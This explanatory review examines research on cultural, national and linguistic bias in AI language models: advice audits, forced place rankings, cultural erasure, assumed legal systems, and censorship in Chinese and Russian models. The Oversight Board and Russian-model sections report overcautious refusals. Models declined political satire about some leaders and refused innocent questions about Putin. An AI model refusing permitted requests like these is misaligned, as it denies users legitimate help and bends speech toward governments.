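The rescaling looks wrong too. Japan's anchor is exactly 5.00 on two of the items, which the formula would produce only if every Japanese respondent had given the most individualist answer available. The calculation probably stretched each item so that the lowest country in some larger group got 1 and the highest got 5. The anchors would then only show where countries stand relative to each other, and subtracting them from an advice score would have no clear meaning. The worked example is also inconsistent with the paper's table. It uses 2.08 as India's anchor for the career dilemma, but that is India's average over all five items, and the table gives 1.00 for this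 one. With 1.00, the misalignment would be +2.90.

Averaging the published anchors and scores by country shows how much depends on the anchors. (Small differences from the paper's own gaps are due to rounding.)

| Country | Average anchor | Average advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
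| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The advice for Japanese users had an ordinary score, between those for China and Mexico. Japan's anchor is unusual, however, because it places Japan well above the United States on individualism. With the American anchor, Japan's gap would be about +0.1 and the reversal would disappear. On the four dilemmas where Japan's anchor is 5.00, no reply could have produced a positive gap.

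The paper also lists India's gap as one of the two largest, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger ones. The American gap is nearly as large as India's, which is odd if the gap measures how far Western values intrude on other societies. The size of the sample doesn't correct these problems, because a wrong anchor for a dilemma in one country shifts every reply to it there by the same amount.

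The scoring also has problems. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's, and no human checked a sample of them. The judges saw the user's country in their instructions, so they may have scored identical advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. In most of the dilemmas, the writer already disagrees with the family. The woman in the career dilemma writes, "I do not want to give up my career." A model with no bias about marriage could score as individualist just by helping her do what she wants.

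The advice scores without the anchors are a little more informative. They average above the midpoint of 3 in every country, but only slightly for India, where the replies were much more family-minded than elsewhere. This is some evidence that the models lean towards individualism and that they adjust to the user.

Pourdavood found much less adjustment. That study also turned each survey item into a request for advice, such as one from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. Adding a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" changed the position Claude took in only 138 of 545 comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the named country's average. Naming a country had an average effect size of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for Claude in the audit.

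Pourdavood's result probably deserves more weight. The judge in that study, another copy of Claude, did not receive the user's message, so it had no direct information about the country. A human coder also scored 40 of the replies and agreed closely with the judge. Only 3.5% of Claude's replies left the matter to the user's values or culture, and 80% of its replies on gender and family were direct recommendations.

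### Whether advice should match local opinion

The audit counts every gap as misalignment, which assumes that good advice for a Nigerian is the advice most Nigerians would give. Many people would reject that assumption. Pourdavood describes two positions. A universalist thinks everyone is owed advice based on equality and personal autonomy, so giving the same advice everywhere is a virtue. A pluralist objects that this treats one set of values as right for all societies and overlooks the circumstances people have to live in.

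Matching the majority works worst for people who disagree with it. Suppose that 80% of people in the woman's country think a wife should stop working if her husband asks. A model that matched them would tell her to resign, which her husband and both families have already told her. The people who ask such questions are also unlikely to be typical. If those who disagree with the majority are five times as likely to ask, their share of the people asking is

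(20 × 5) / (20 × 5 + 80) = 56%

so a model that followed national opinion would side against most of the users who raised the question.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) object more generally to sorting people into demographic groups, because it can hide individual differences or produce stereotypes. They propose fitting a system to each person's values instead. That suits the woman, who has said what she wants. But if her husband describes the quarrel from his side in the same app, a system fitted to his values might tell him that he is right.

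The pluralist's best argument is that the same advice can have different consequences in different places. If a wife who defies her in-laws could lose her home or her children, telling her to follow her heart is bad advice, whether or not her in-laws are right. She needs to know what the local law says, what she could lose and who could help. A model can take these local facts into account without adopting the majority's view of what wives owe their husbands. It can't separate facts from values completely, because deciding how much a family rift should count against a career is itself a value judgement.

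An individualist default can fail dissenters too. A woman in Stockholm may want to leave her job to bring up her children while her husband and friends think she is throwing her life away. A researcher could test how a model handles such cases by writing each dilemma twice and changing only what the writer wants, which the audit did not do. A model that supports the woman whether she wants to leave her job or keep it is deferring to its users, while one that supports her only if she wants to keep working is taking a side on how married women should live.

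## How models treat places, legal systems and institutions

Answers about places and laws are often easier to check than advice about marriage, and a model can fail on them in three ways. It can make a factual error, such as saying that Spain's emergency number is 911 when it is 112. It can treat countries unequally, such as by rating the same earnings report as riskier when the company is Nigerian than when it is Norwegian. It can also rely on an unstated default, as when someone asks in Spanish for "the emergency number" and the model answers 911, which is correct for Mexico but not for Spain.

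### Twenty million choices between places

For *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham made GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two places 20.3 million times. They asked the questions in English between March and May 2025. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A standing instruction told the model to reply only with a name and ended with "You have to pick one."

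The places came at four scales: 197 countries, 77 American and Brazilian states, 170 American and British cities, and 162 neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because on some questions the model always chose whichever country came first. For countries, that meant 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per topic. The smaller places brought this to 65,328, and there were 311 topics, from better bread to smellier people:

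65,328 × 311 ≈ 20.3 million

A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose its rival both times. If the two answers differed, neither place's score changed.

The rankings mostly favoured rich places. On the map of "where is smarter", all the high-income countries were in the top group and most of Africa was in the lowest, with Chad last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District scored far above Amazonas and Maranhão, which are in a part of the country where most people are mixed-race, Black or Indigenous. The model tended to rate people as more beautiful in the whiter or richer neighbourhoods of all three cities. Among American states, it ranked those on the Pacific coast and in New England as having the happiest people and those in the Deep South as having the least happy.

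This is mainly unequal treatment, because the question gives no reason to think people in one country are smarter than people in another. But some rankings have a factual basis. Switzerland is safer than a country at war, so ranking it higher for safety is not bias. The most likely harm is to decisions about where to travel, hire or invest, especially if the person asking knows little about either place.

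Kerche and colleagues sort the results into five overlapping kinds of bias:

| Bias | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Favours places with plenty of accessible text, especially in English | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | Repeats words that often occur together | "Smarter" goes with rich countries |
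| Averaging | Condenses varied sources into one popular theme | Iran ranks first for poetry, perhaps because Rumi and Hafez are famous |
| Trope | Recycles a cliché | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Substitutes something countable for something that is not | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because they have a lot of venture capital |

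The typology is an interpretation of the maps, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not compare the rankings with other data. Several of the labels can fit the same result. French bread, for example, is both a cliché and the subject of plenty of English text. The researchers also use a shortage of text to explain both why much of Africa ranks low for "artsy" people and why Nigeria ranks high for musicians, reasoning that a few famous names can dominate when there is little text. Because a shortage of text could explain either a high or a low rank, it can't predict which one a place will get. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating some of the questions on a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and counting how often each place appears in that data alongside words like "bread" or "smart".

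### Whether such bias can be corrected

The paper claims that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI", but the study did not try any correction, so it can't show that none would work. The university's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026), similarly describes the biases as structural features rather than errors that developers can simply correct.

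The study also tested only one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was small when the study began and is now old. The researchers compared it with the larger GPT-4o on only one topic (which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly), where the two models' choices differed by 3%. The twenty million answers therefore describe GPT-4o-mini very precisely but are weak evidence about any other model. Some support comes from earlier work by Manvi and colleagues, which also found that models rate people in richer areas as more likeable, attractive and intelligent.

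The instruction to pick one matters even more, because it rules out an answer that names several. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in its ordinary chat window for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and named countries for each, without declaring a winner. The countries were all rich and mostly Western, so the lean was still there.

Even under the instruction, about 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insulting questions, such as which country has uglier, lazier or more stupid people, and least common for questions about safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human ratings during post-training caused the refusals. If so, developers had already corrected part of the problem, but mainly for the rudest questions rather than those most likely to affect a decision.

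Models also differ a good deal in how readily they make baseless choices. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on 100 questions between July and September 2024. One question was whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. The prompt gave no other information and requested a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 chose a region 95% of the time, GPT-4o 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25%. The test doesn't record which region a model prefers, so a model that always chose a region at random would get the worst possible score. Still, GPT-3.5 chose a region nearly four times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the habit isn't intrinsic to the technology.

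A weaker version of the claim in Kerche and colleagues' abstract is more plausible. Models learn associations between places and qualities from text, and a model that declines to rank countries may still have them. Developers can change how a model uses these associations, but outsiders have fewer options. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) points out that reducing bias by fine-tuning is expensive and requires a model's weights, which the owners of closed models don't release. Kerche and colleagues' recommendations are closer to the weaker claim. They suggest several changes, such as requiring clear evidence before a model makes claims about a group's competence, and expect these to reduce the harm without removing its causes.

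### Places a model leaves out

A forced choice between two places can't reveal which places a model never mentions, because the question names both. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) used open questions to study this. They borrow the idea of cultural erasure from research on newspapers and television, and divide it into omission, where a culture doesn't appear, and simplification, where it appears only as a caricature.

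To measure omission, one study gave Google's PaLM 2 prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 replies covering seven interests. Southern Europe came up in 49% of them, and Western Europe and Eastern Asia in 41% each. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa and the Caribbean. Omission also affected rich places such as Stockholm and Copenhagen, since London was the only Northern European city mentioned. Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe.

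Any short answer to a traveller who asks where to see art has to leave out nearly every city, and Paris is a good suggestion. The problem is that the model's answers to everyone who asks rely on the same unstated assumption about where art is found. If enough travellers followed them, crowded cities would get more visitors and places like Dakar would lose income, even if no traveller received bad advice.

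To study simplification, the team had an earlier model, PaLM, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three annotators marked the themes in each. European and North American cities scored highest for culture, while nine of the ten lowest scorers were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten highest scorers for economic themes were also in Africa or Asia. Almost half of the 50 cities are on those two continents, so chance would put about five in any group of ten. The culture result is well above that, but the economic result is not remarkable.

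The figures for Africa alone are more convincing. Annotators found economic themes in 20% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly more than for any other continent. They found culture in only 21%, and a fifth of the descriptions should have covered it anyway, because one of the five prompts asked about the city's culture.

Simplifying a place is a form of unequal treatment, even when every sentence in the description is true. PaLM's account of Mogadishu was about the civil war, which was real, but people there also write poetry and get married. Factual errors are a separate problem, and they affected rich cities too. One description of Tokyo said its airport was named after a former prime minister called Narita, but Narita is the city where the airport stands.

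All these results are out of date, because the annotators worked in December 2022 and Google has since replaced both models. The distinction between omission and simplification is still useful to an auditor, because the two faults need different remedies. Mentioning Mogadishu more often would reduce omission, but it would worsen simplification if every mention were about the war.

### The same sentence about another country

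It is hard to say how far a ranking of "vibes" is from the truth. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoid this problem by writing sentences meant to settle the answer, then changing only the name. In one example, "X circulated an ambitious policy roadmap", but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". A model asked to label this as credible or not credible should choose "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

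The audit covers countries, 1,200 companies and 984 politicians. It gives each group four tasks, including breaches of international law and humanitarian urgency for countries, and financial risk and regulatory violations for companies. With about 1,000 sentences per task, 16 open-weight models, three languages and four styles of prompt, it produced 1.9 billion data points. Each label has a weight, with higher weights for more favourable labels, and the score for a country in a given sentence is

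raw score = Σ (weight of label × probability of label)

bias score = (raw score − mean for all countries) / standard deviation for all countries

The researchers then averaged the bias scores over sentences and tasks. Western industrialised countries had an average score of +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Sweden scored highest, at +0.62, and North Korea lowest, at −1.26. Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, but the gap was much smaller (+0.045 against −0.023). PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored lowest among companies. Scores could depend heavily on the task. Israel's, for example, were positive on three tasks but strongly negative on breaches of international law.

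Because these scores are in standard deviations, they don't show how often a model changed its label. Suppose a model gives "credible" a probability of 3% when the sentence names Sweden and 1% when it names Algeria. With weights of 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible", the raw scores are 1.03 and 1.01. If the standard deviation across countries is 0.01, Sweden scores two standard deviations higher, even though the model labels both sentences "not credible". The audit shows convincingly that names affect the probabilities, but an agency that uses only the final label might see little difference.

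Some of the sentences also don't contain enough information to determine the answer. In one, a company "faced noticeable delays and irregularities", and the model has to judge its financial risk. A careful analyst would want to know which company it was, since the same delay is more serious for one already in default. The paper acknowledges that its scores may partly reflect world knowledge. When the text does determine the answer, as when executives face charges of widespread accounting fraud, a label that depends on the company's name is both unequal treatment and a factual error.

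The harm depends on what the label is used for. A bank that screened borrowers with such a model could charge a sound Kenyan firm more than a Danish one with the same accounts. But in the humanitarian task, "critical" urgency has the lowest weight, so a low score means that the model rated people's need for help as more urgent. The gap between rich and poor countries was widest on this task. An aid agency that followed the model's labels would send more help to the poor countries, which might be a mistake in a particular case but is odd to count as a penalty.

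The paper also reports that instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) reduced these biases without changing their direction. However, it gives the same two figures, 0.346 and 0.432, for this reduction and for a different one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones. Prompting in Chinese or Russian weakened the biases but did not remove the preference for Western countries.

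### Which country's law the model assumes

The sentences in that audit always name the country, company or politician they are about, but people asking about their own taxes or pensions often don't mention which country they live in. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on such subjects that didn't name a country, for example "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave the prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four American (including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three Chinese. They ran each prompt with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded whose rules each one described. A second annotator checked 150 of them and agreed on 83%.

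Combining the seven models gives these percentages for two of the three conditions. (The instruction to be helpful made little difference to how often models settled on one country.)

| Whose rules the reply described | English, no system prompt | Chinese, no system prompt | English, one answer only | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| China | 3.6 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 53.3 |
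| Another single country or region | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Several countries | 46.2 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None in particular | 25.5 | 35.5 | 8.3 | 42.9 |

All seven models were more likely to assume China when prompted in Chinese and the United States when prompted in English. When the prompt didn't demand one answer, they handled the English prompts fairly well, and more than 70% of those replies compared several countries or stayed general. Demanding one answer tripled the share of English replies that assumed the United States. In Chinese, it hardly changed how often models assumed China, because they already did so about half the time. *The silicon gaze* used the same kind of pressure throughout, which is a good reason to be careful with its results.

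The prompts contained some clues about location that the researchers did not intend. The English ones use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese ones are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one contains the mainland's legal term for administrative reconsideration. Guessing a location from these clues is sensible, but the user still doesn't learn that the model guessed. The prompts are also bare headings rather than questions a worried person would type.

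This unstated default becomes an error only for some users. The account of Chinese unemployment insurance may be accurate, but it doesn't help a Mandarin speaker who has lost a job in Toronto. That user could apply to the wrong office or miss a benefit, and recent immigrants are the least likely to notice the mistake. The study did not observe any users, so nobody knows how often this happens.

The problem seems to occur with real questions as well as artificial prompts. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had asked chatbots, such as "When was the first child labor law passed?", and tested three widely used models on them. Assuming an American context was among the four most common faults, and letting the models search the web did not consistently improve their answers.

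Outside English and Chinese, the best evidence comes from Mor-Lan and colleagues, who asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages about things like tax years, drinking ages and voltages. In languages other than English, an average of 50% of the replies included the American answer. If the models had answered only for places where people speak the language, this would have happened about 26% of the time, because some countries share American rules. (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21.)

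That difference is less serious than it sounds. In 17.5% of replies, the most common case, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. A Korean speaker who asked for the international phone code got those of Korea, the United States and Japan. This is a little parochial but unlikely to mislead anyone. In another 8.7%, the model gave an answer that was right in the United States and in some countries where the language is spoken, but wrong in others. The model replaced the local facts entirely in only 6.5% of replies. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, it gave the date of the American one. An auditor who wants to estimate harm should count these cases separately.

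Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but a model can still get the law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from an online advice forum, removed clues to their location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models of late 2024 to cite and summarise a relevant law, and two qualified lawyers looked up the laws. The share of false answers differed significantly between the cities, even though all three have their laws in English. One model told a defendant in Sydney what happens to people who flee before trial, but cited a section about appeals over revoked parole.

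Here the skew is that models make more factual errors about some places than others. Users who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to rely on the answers and the least able to check them. In the study, researchers asked every question ten times and found that the answers models repeated most consistently were the least likely to be false, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But repeating a question doesn't protect against a wrong default, because a model that assumes a Mandarin speaker in Toronto is in China may correctly describe the same Chinese rules all ten times.

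## Models built in China, Russia and other regions

When Wang and Suresh asked questions in Mandarin about topics such as unemployment insurance, both the American and Chinese models they tested became more likely to assume the questions were about China. The language of the question seemed to matter more than the company's nationality. That may not hold for politics or family advice, which researchers could check by comparing models from different countries.

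A model's cultural bias could come from its developer's culture, its training data, or the language of the question. If the developer matters most, a Chinese model should differ from an American one in every language. If language matters most, the two should give similar answers in any one language, and their answers should change in similar ways when the language changes. The effect of training data is the hardest to isolate because developers everywhere train on much of the same web. A model answering a question in Chinese also draws heavily on what it learned from Chinese text, so an effect of language is often an effect of data too.

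### Answers about the Chinese government

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to models from several countries. The questions asked for facts, opinions or judgements about what ought to happen, and were in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Scores ran from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers scored 0. Ozerov did the study for Vals AI, which sells evaluations of AI models and so has an interest in showing that buyers need them.

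An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the government in a way that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. A true statement can therefore count as pro-China because Beijing also makes it. This means a score of 0 doesn't show that a model is neutral, and the scores are more useful for comparing models.

The main chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. The first six are Chinese, starting with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max, and the last five are American. Country of origin is a poor guide to rank in the middle of the list, where MiMo V2.6 Pro, a Chinese model, comes after three American ones. Some Chinese models' answers also openly criticise the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash gave an answer that began with "Yes" and cited the United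 Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models, so the effects of maker and language reinforce each other. Answers were also slightly more favourable in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

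Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a prompt to guess who is asking, and tested this by adding a standing instruction that the model was working for a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially, and running Chinese models inside software for coding agents seemed to reduce the lean. The ranking is therefore based on free-text chat answers and may not hold for other uses.

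An American company's wish to please Beijing in one language only can't explain the effect on its models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same pattern in the older models GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Ozerov also cites Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when asked in that country's language. Censorship is a likely reason, because if a government removes criticism from the Chinese-language web, anyone who trains a model on that web gets a more flattering sample.

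The website *Model Audit* describes a method for comparing Chinese and English answers. It translates each answer into the other language so that the judges can compare both in one language. Six models from five companies, including DeepSeek, then choose the answer that reflects better on the country. Translation guards against bias toward answers in one language, though machine translation may also flatten differences in tone.

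### What governments require

Some of the Chinese models' behaviour is clearly deliberate. Chinese companies must follow content rules on some political topics. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) cites many reports that DeepSeek would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The refusals more likely come from post-training or a filter around the model than from a shortage of training text, because the English-language web has plenty about both topics.

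Researchers at the China Media Project also got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe "specific guidelines" for giving positive answers about China's reputation. The description may not reflect real guidelines, since a model can generate a false account of its own instructions.

Counting only refusals misses much of the political bias in Chinese models. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models with ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. Ten claims are a small sample, but because they are all false, the test doesn't penalise models for making true statements that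 Beijing likes.

In Russia, refusal seems to be the more common method of censorship. Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* cites a 2025 study that found high levels of "hard censorship" (outright refusals, as opposed to biased or incomplete answers) in GigaChat and YandexGPT.

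Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026. It creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, and stricter rules on which models qualify take effect in March 2027. To qualify for either, a model must pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law does not list forbidden questions. Yandex, which makes such models, may help design the test for them. It has offered the government a design for a dataset to test for these values, according to CNews' *Yandex is creating a test of AI's conformity with spiritual and moral values* (2026).

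The 2025 study found the refusals before this law existed, so the law can't have caused them. Russia already restricted speech about the war in Ukraine and other subjects, and the Atlantic Council expects developers to go beyond what the law requires. "State-required" can therefore mean anything from a written rule to a company's guess about what officials want, and an outsider who sees only the answers usually can't tell which. In December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport was still calling for the state to build its preferred ideology into AI, which suggests he didn't think the existing models had enough of it.

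### American models and foreign speech laws

Models can also refuse political requests in ways that match a foreign government's laws, even when there is no sign that the government asked for this. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers asked each model seven questions about each of four leaders or institutions per place, and asked each question five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 got a response.

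Two of the seven questions asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The report gives both rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Maker's country | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16 | 59 |
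| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0 | 0 |

The country where a model was built explains little of its behaviour here. The two DeepSeek models behave much like Gemini 3 Pro and Llama, while Google's two models behave quite differently from each other. Claude Sonnet 4 made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. In some refusals it cited a general policy against criticising political leaders.

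Taiwan had an unusually high refusal rate for a permissive place. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The report's figures for the remaining models seem to have some names in the wrong rows, because they show a 25% refusal rate on Taiwan for Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text. Based on the overall refusal rates, the 25% row matches DeepSeek-V3. If that is right, the Chinese model refused more often on Taiwan, as one would expect, but the increase was larger for both Claude models tested.

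When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, so these refusals shouldn't be read as sympathy for autocrats. The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, but often because of the danger to protesters. Safety training that makes a model cautious about risky situations could produce this pattern without any bias in favor of the rulers. The Board says it can't determine the cause. It also asked only in English, from an Australian address, so the results don't show what a user in Bangkok would get.

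### Facts, values and habits of thought

Most questions have no official answer, and for these the language of the question often affects a model's answer more than who built the model. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked small models from Korea, China, Japan and the United States 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name or dialling code. By human scoring, when asked in English, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 gave the American answer 56% of the time and the Chinese answer 9%. When asked in Chinese, the American model Llama 3 gave the Chinese answer 53% of the time and the American answer 16%. In eleven of the twelve pairings of a model with a foreign language, the answers favoured the country of the language.

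This is a likely result of how the question is worded, since the language it is asked in is the only clue to which country "your" refers to. On territorial disputes, such as the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, the model's origin had more influence, especially when its own country was involved.

Russian studies have also found that the language of a question affects a model's answers. Gertsen's *Russian scientists have studied AI's cultural code* reports a 2026 study which found that models take on the values of the people who train them, mainly during alignment (part of post-training). GigaChat and YandexGPT, which are aligned in Russia, reproduced the Russian context more accurately than other models, but the language of the question still affected answers more than the choice of model did. Another study, from the Russian business school Skolkovo,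 found significant differences between these two models and American and Chinese ones. However, the results on Hofstede's scales shifted when the researchers changed the language, and they concluded that the standard tests reveal less about a model's culture than they appear to.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, doubt that a model's country of origin or the language of the prompt explains much about its cultural leanings. They gave eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology to two pairs of systems, GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 from OpenAI and ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0 from Baidu, in English and Chinese, with 100 runs per condition. One task asks which two of "seagull, sky, dog" go together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, while Americans more often pair it with the dog. GPT-4o made the "East Asian" kind of choice more often than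 ERNIE did.

The paper's summary lists 18 comparisons with human results:

| | Matched the human pattern | Contradicted it | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese against American systems | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Chinese against English prompts | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture", meaning patterns that come from training and don't correspond to any human group. They cite ERNIE, which gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs when asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm and pleasant emotions. They attribute this to post-training that rewards a cheerful assistant, though they had no base model to compare ERNIE with.

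The study is good evidence against assuming that a Chinese model responds like a Chinese person, but much weaker evidence that nationality has no effect, because it tested only one company from each country. Some of the tasks may also measure something other than culture. DALL-E 3 put more extra objects into its landscapes than iRAG did, which the paper treats as an East Asian trait, but the hidden step that rewrites short DALL-E 3 prompts into detailed ones may have added them. The English and Chinese versions also differed in content. For example, a latecomer at work is called "Z" in the English story but has an ordinary Chinese name in the Chinese one.

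Results on values are just as mixed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which Chinese models scored higher on collectivism, and one by Haslett and colleagues (2025) in which Chinese models kept American values. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found bias in DeepSeek-R1's cultural and lifestyle content as well as its politics. Yet The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (2025) reports that both models reached the top six in a ranking by Christian values, which an American company, Gloo, designed and ran. Neither the Chinese state nor Chinese custom seems likely to explain that result.

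### Regional models on foreign foundations

A developer in one country can release a model that was mostly trained in another. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start with one whose weights are public and train it further on local material. Qwen was the base for 39% of the new fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives.

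The anthropologist Gareth Barkin argues in Asia Times that such models keep the outlook of their base. One example he gives is SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia from the national programme AI Singapore. In his view, local training adds vocabulary and cultural information, but the "core logic" remains American. He doesn't report testing SEA-LION. He experimented with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using Indonesian concepts such as *malu*, a feeling close to shame that reflects awareness of one's place among others. When asked to define *malu*, the models mentioned its social side. When it came up in a story about someone's problem, they treated it as a private emotion to manage by building confidence.

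Someone could test Barkin's claim by putting both kinds of question to SEA-LION and to the model it was built on. If local training added only information, SEA-LION would give better definitions but the same advice. AI Singapore has built versions on both American models and Qwen, and comparing them would help show what each base contributes.

Kim and Kim's data allow a rough comparison of this kind, although they did not present it as one. They tested both Llama 3 8B and a Korean model, Bllossom 8B, which is Llama 3 8B with further training in Korean. The figures are the percentage of answers that were right for the country of the question's language.

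| Language of the question | Bllossom, human scoring | Llama 3, human scoring | Bllossom, GPT-4o scoring | Llama 3, GPT-4o scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 87 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Chinese | 51 | 53 | 41 | 39 |
| Japanese | 46 | 46 | 30 | 27 |
| English | 47 | 59 | 31 | 34 |

The human raters' scores showed that Korean training doubled the share of Korean answers to questions in Korean and changed little in Chinese or Japanese. As a side effect, Bllossom also gave Korean answers to 49% of the questions in Japanese. But GPT-4o's scores, based on a fixed answer key, showed almost no improvement even in Korean. The human scores are probably better because the raters could accept valid answers that the key lacked, but the two sets of scores differed by 44 points for one model, which is a reason for caution. The questions also covered only facts, so they don't test Barkin's point about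 advice.

The best measurement of political answers is of Qwen. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions lean less towards China and endorse official positions less often than the original, but that the original's lean "can still creep out". Further training can evidently reduce the lean a model inherits from its base model without removing it.

Russia will depend on the same approach. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) says that almost all the major Russian models are based on foreign ones, and the new law lets a "national" model use foreign components with open licences. A model could therefore pass an official test of Russian values even if most of its pretraining happened abroad. This is less contradictory if values enter mainly in post-training, as the Russian study found.

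### Which explanation fits which answers

A model's maker affects its answers most on topics where the maker's government has a position to defend. Silence about Tiananmen and refusals to discuss Putin are hard to explain any other way, and Chinese models generally lean further towards the Chinese government's positions than American models do. Even on these topics, models from different companies under the same government differ widely.

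The language of a question is the best guide to which country's institutions the user means, because it is often the only clue to where the user lives. Training data explains why American models describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese. This difference can arise without any company intending it, and developers could change it with different training text or post-training.

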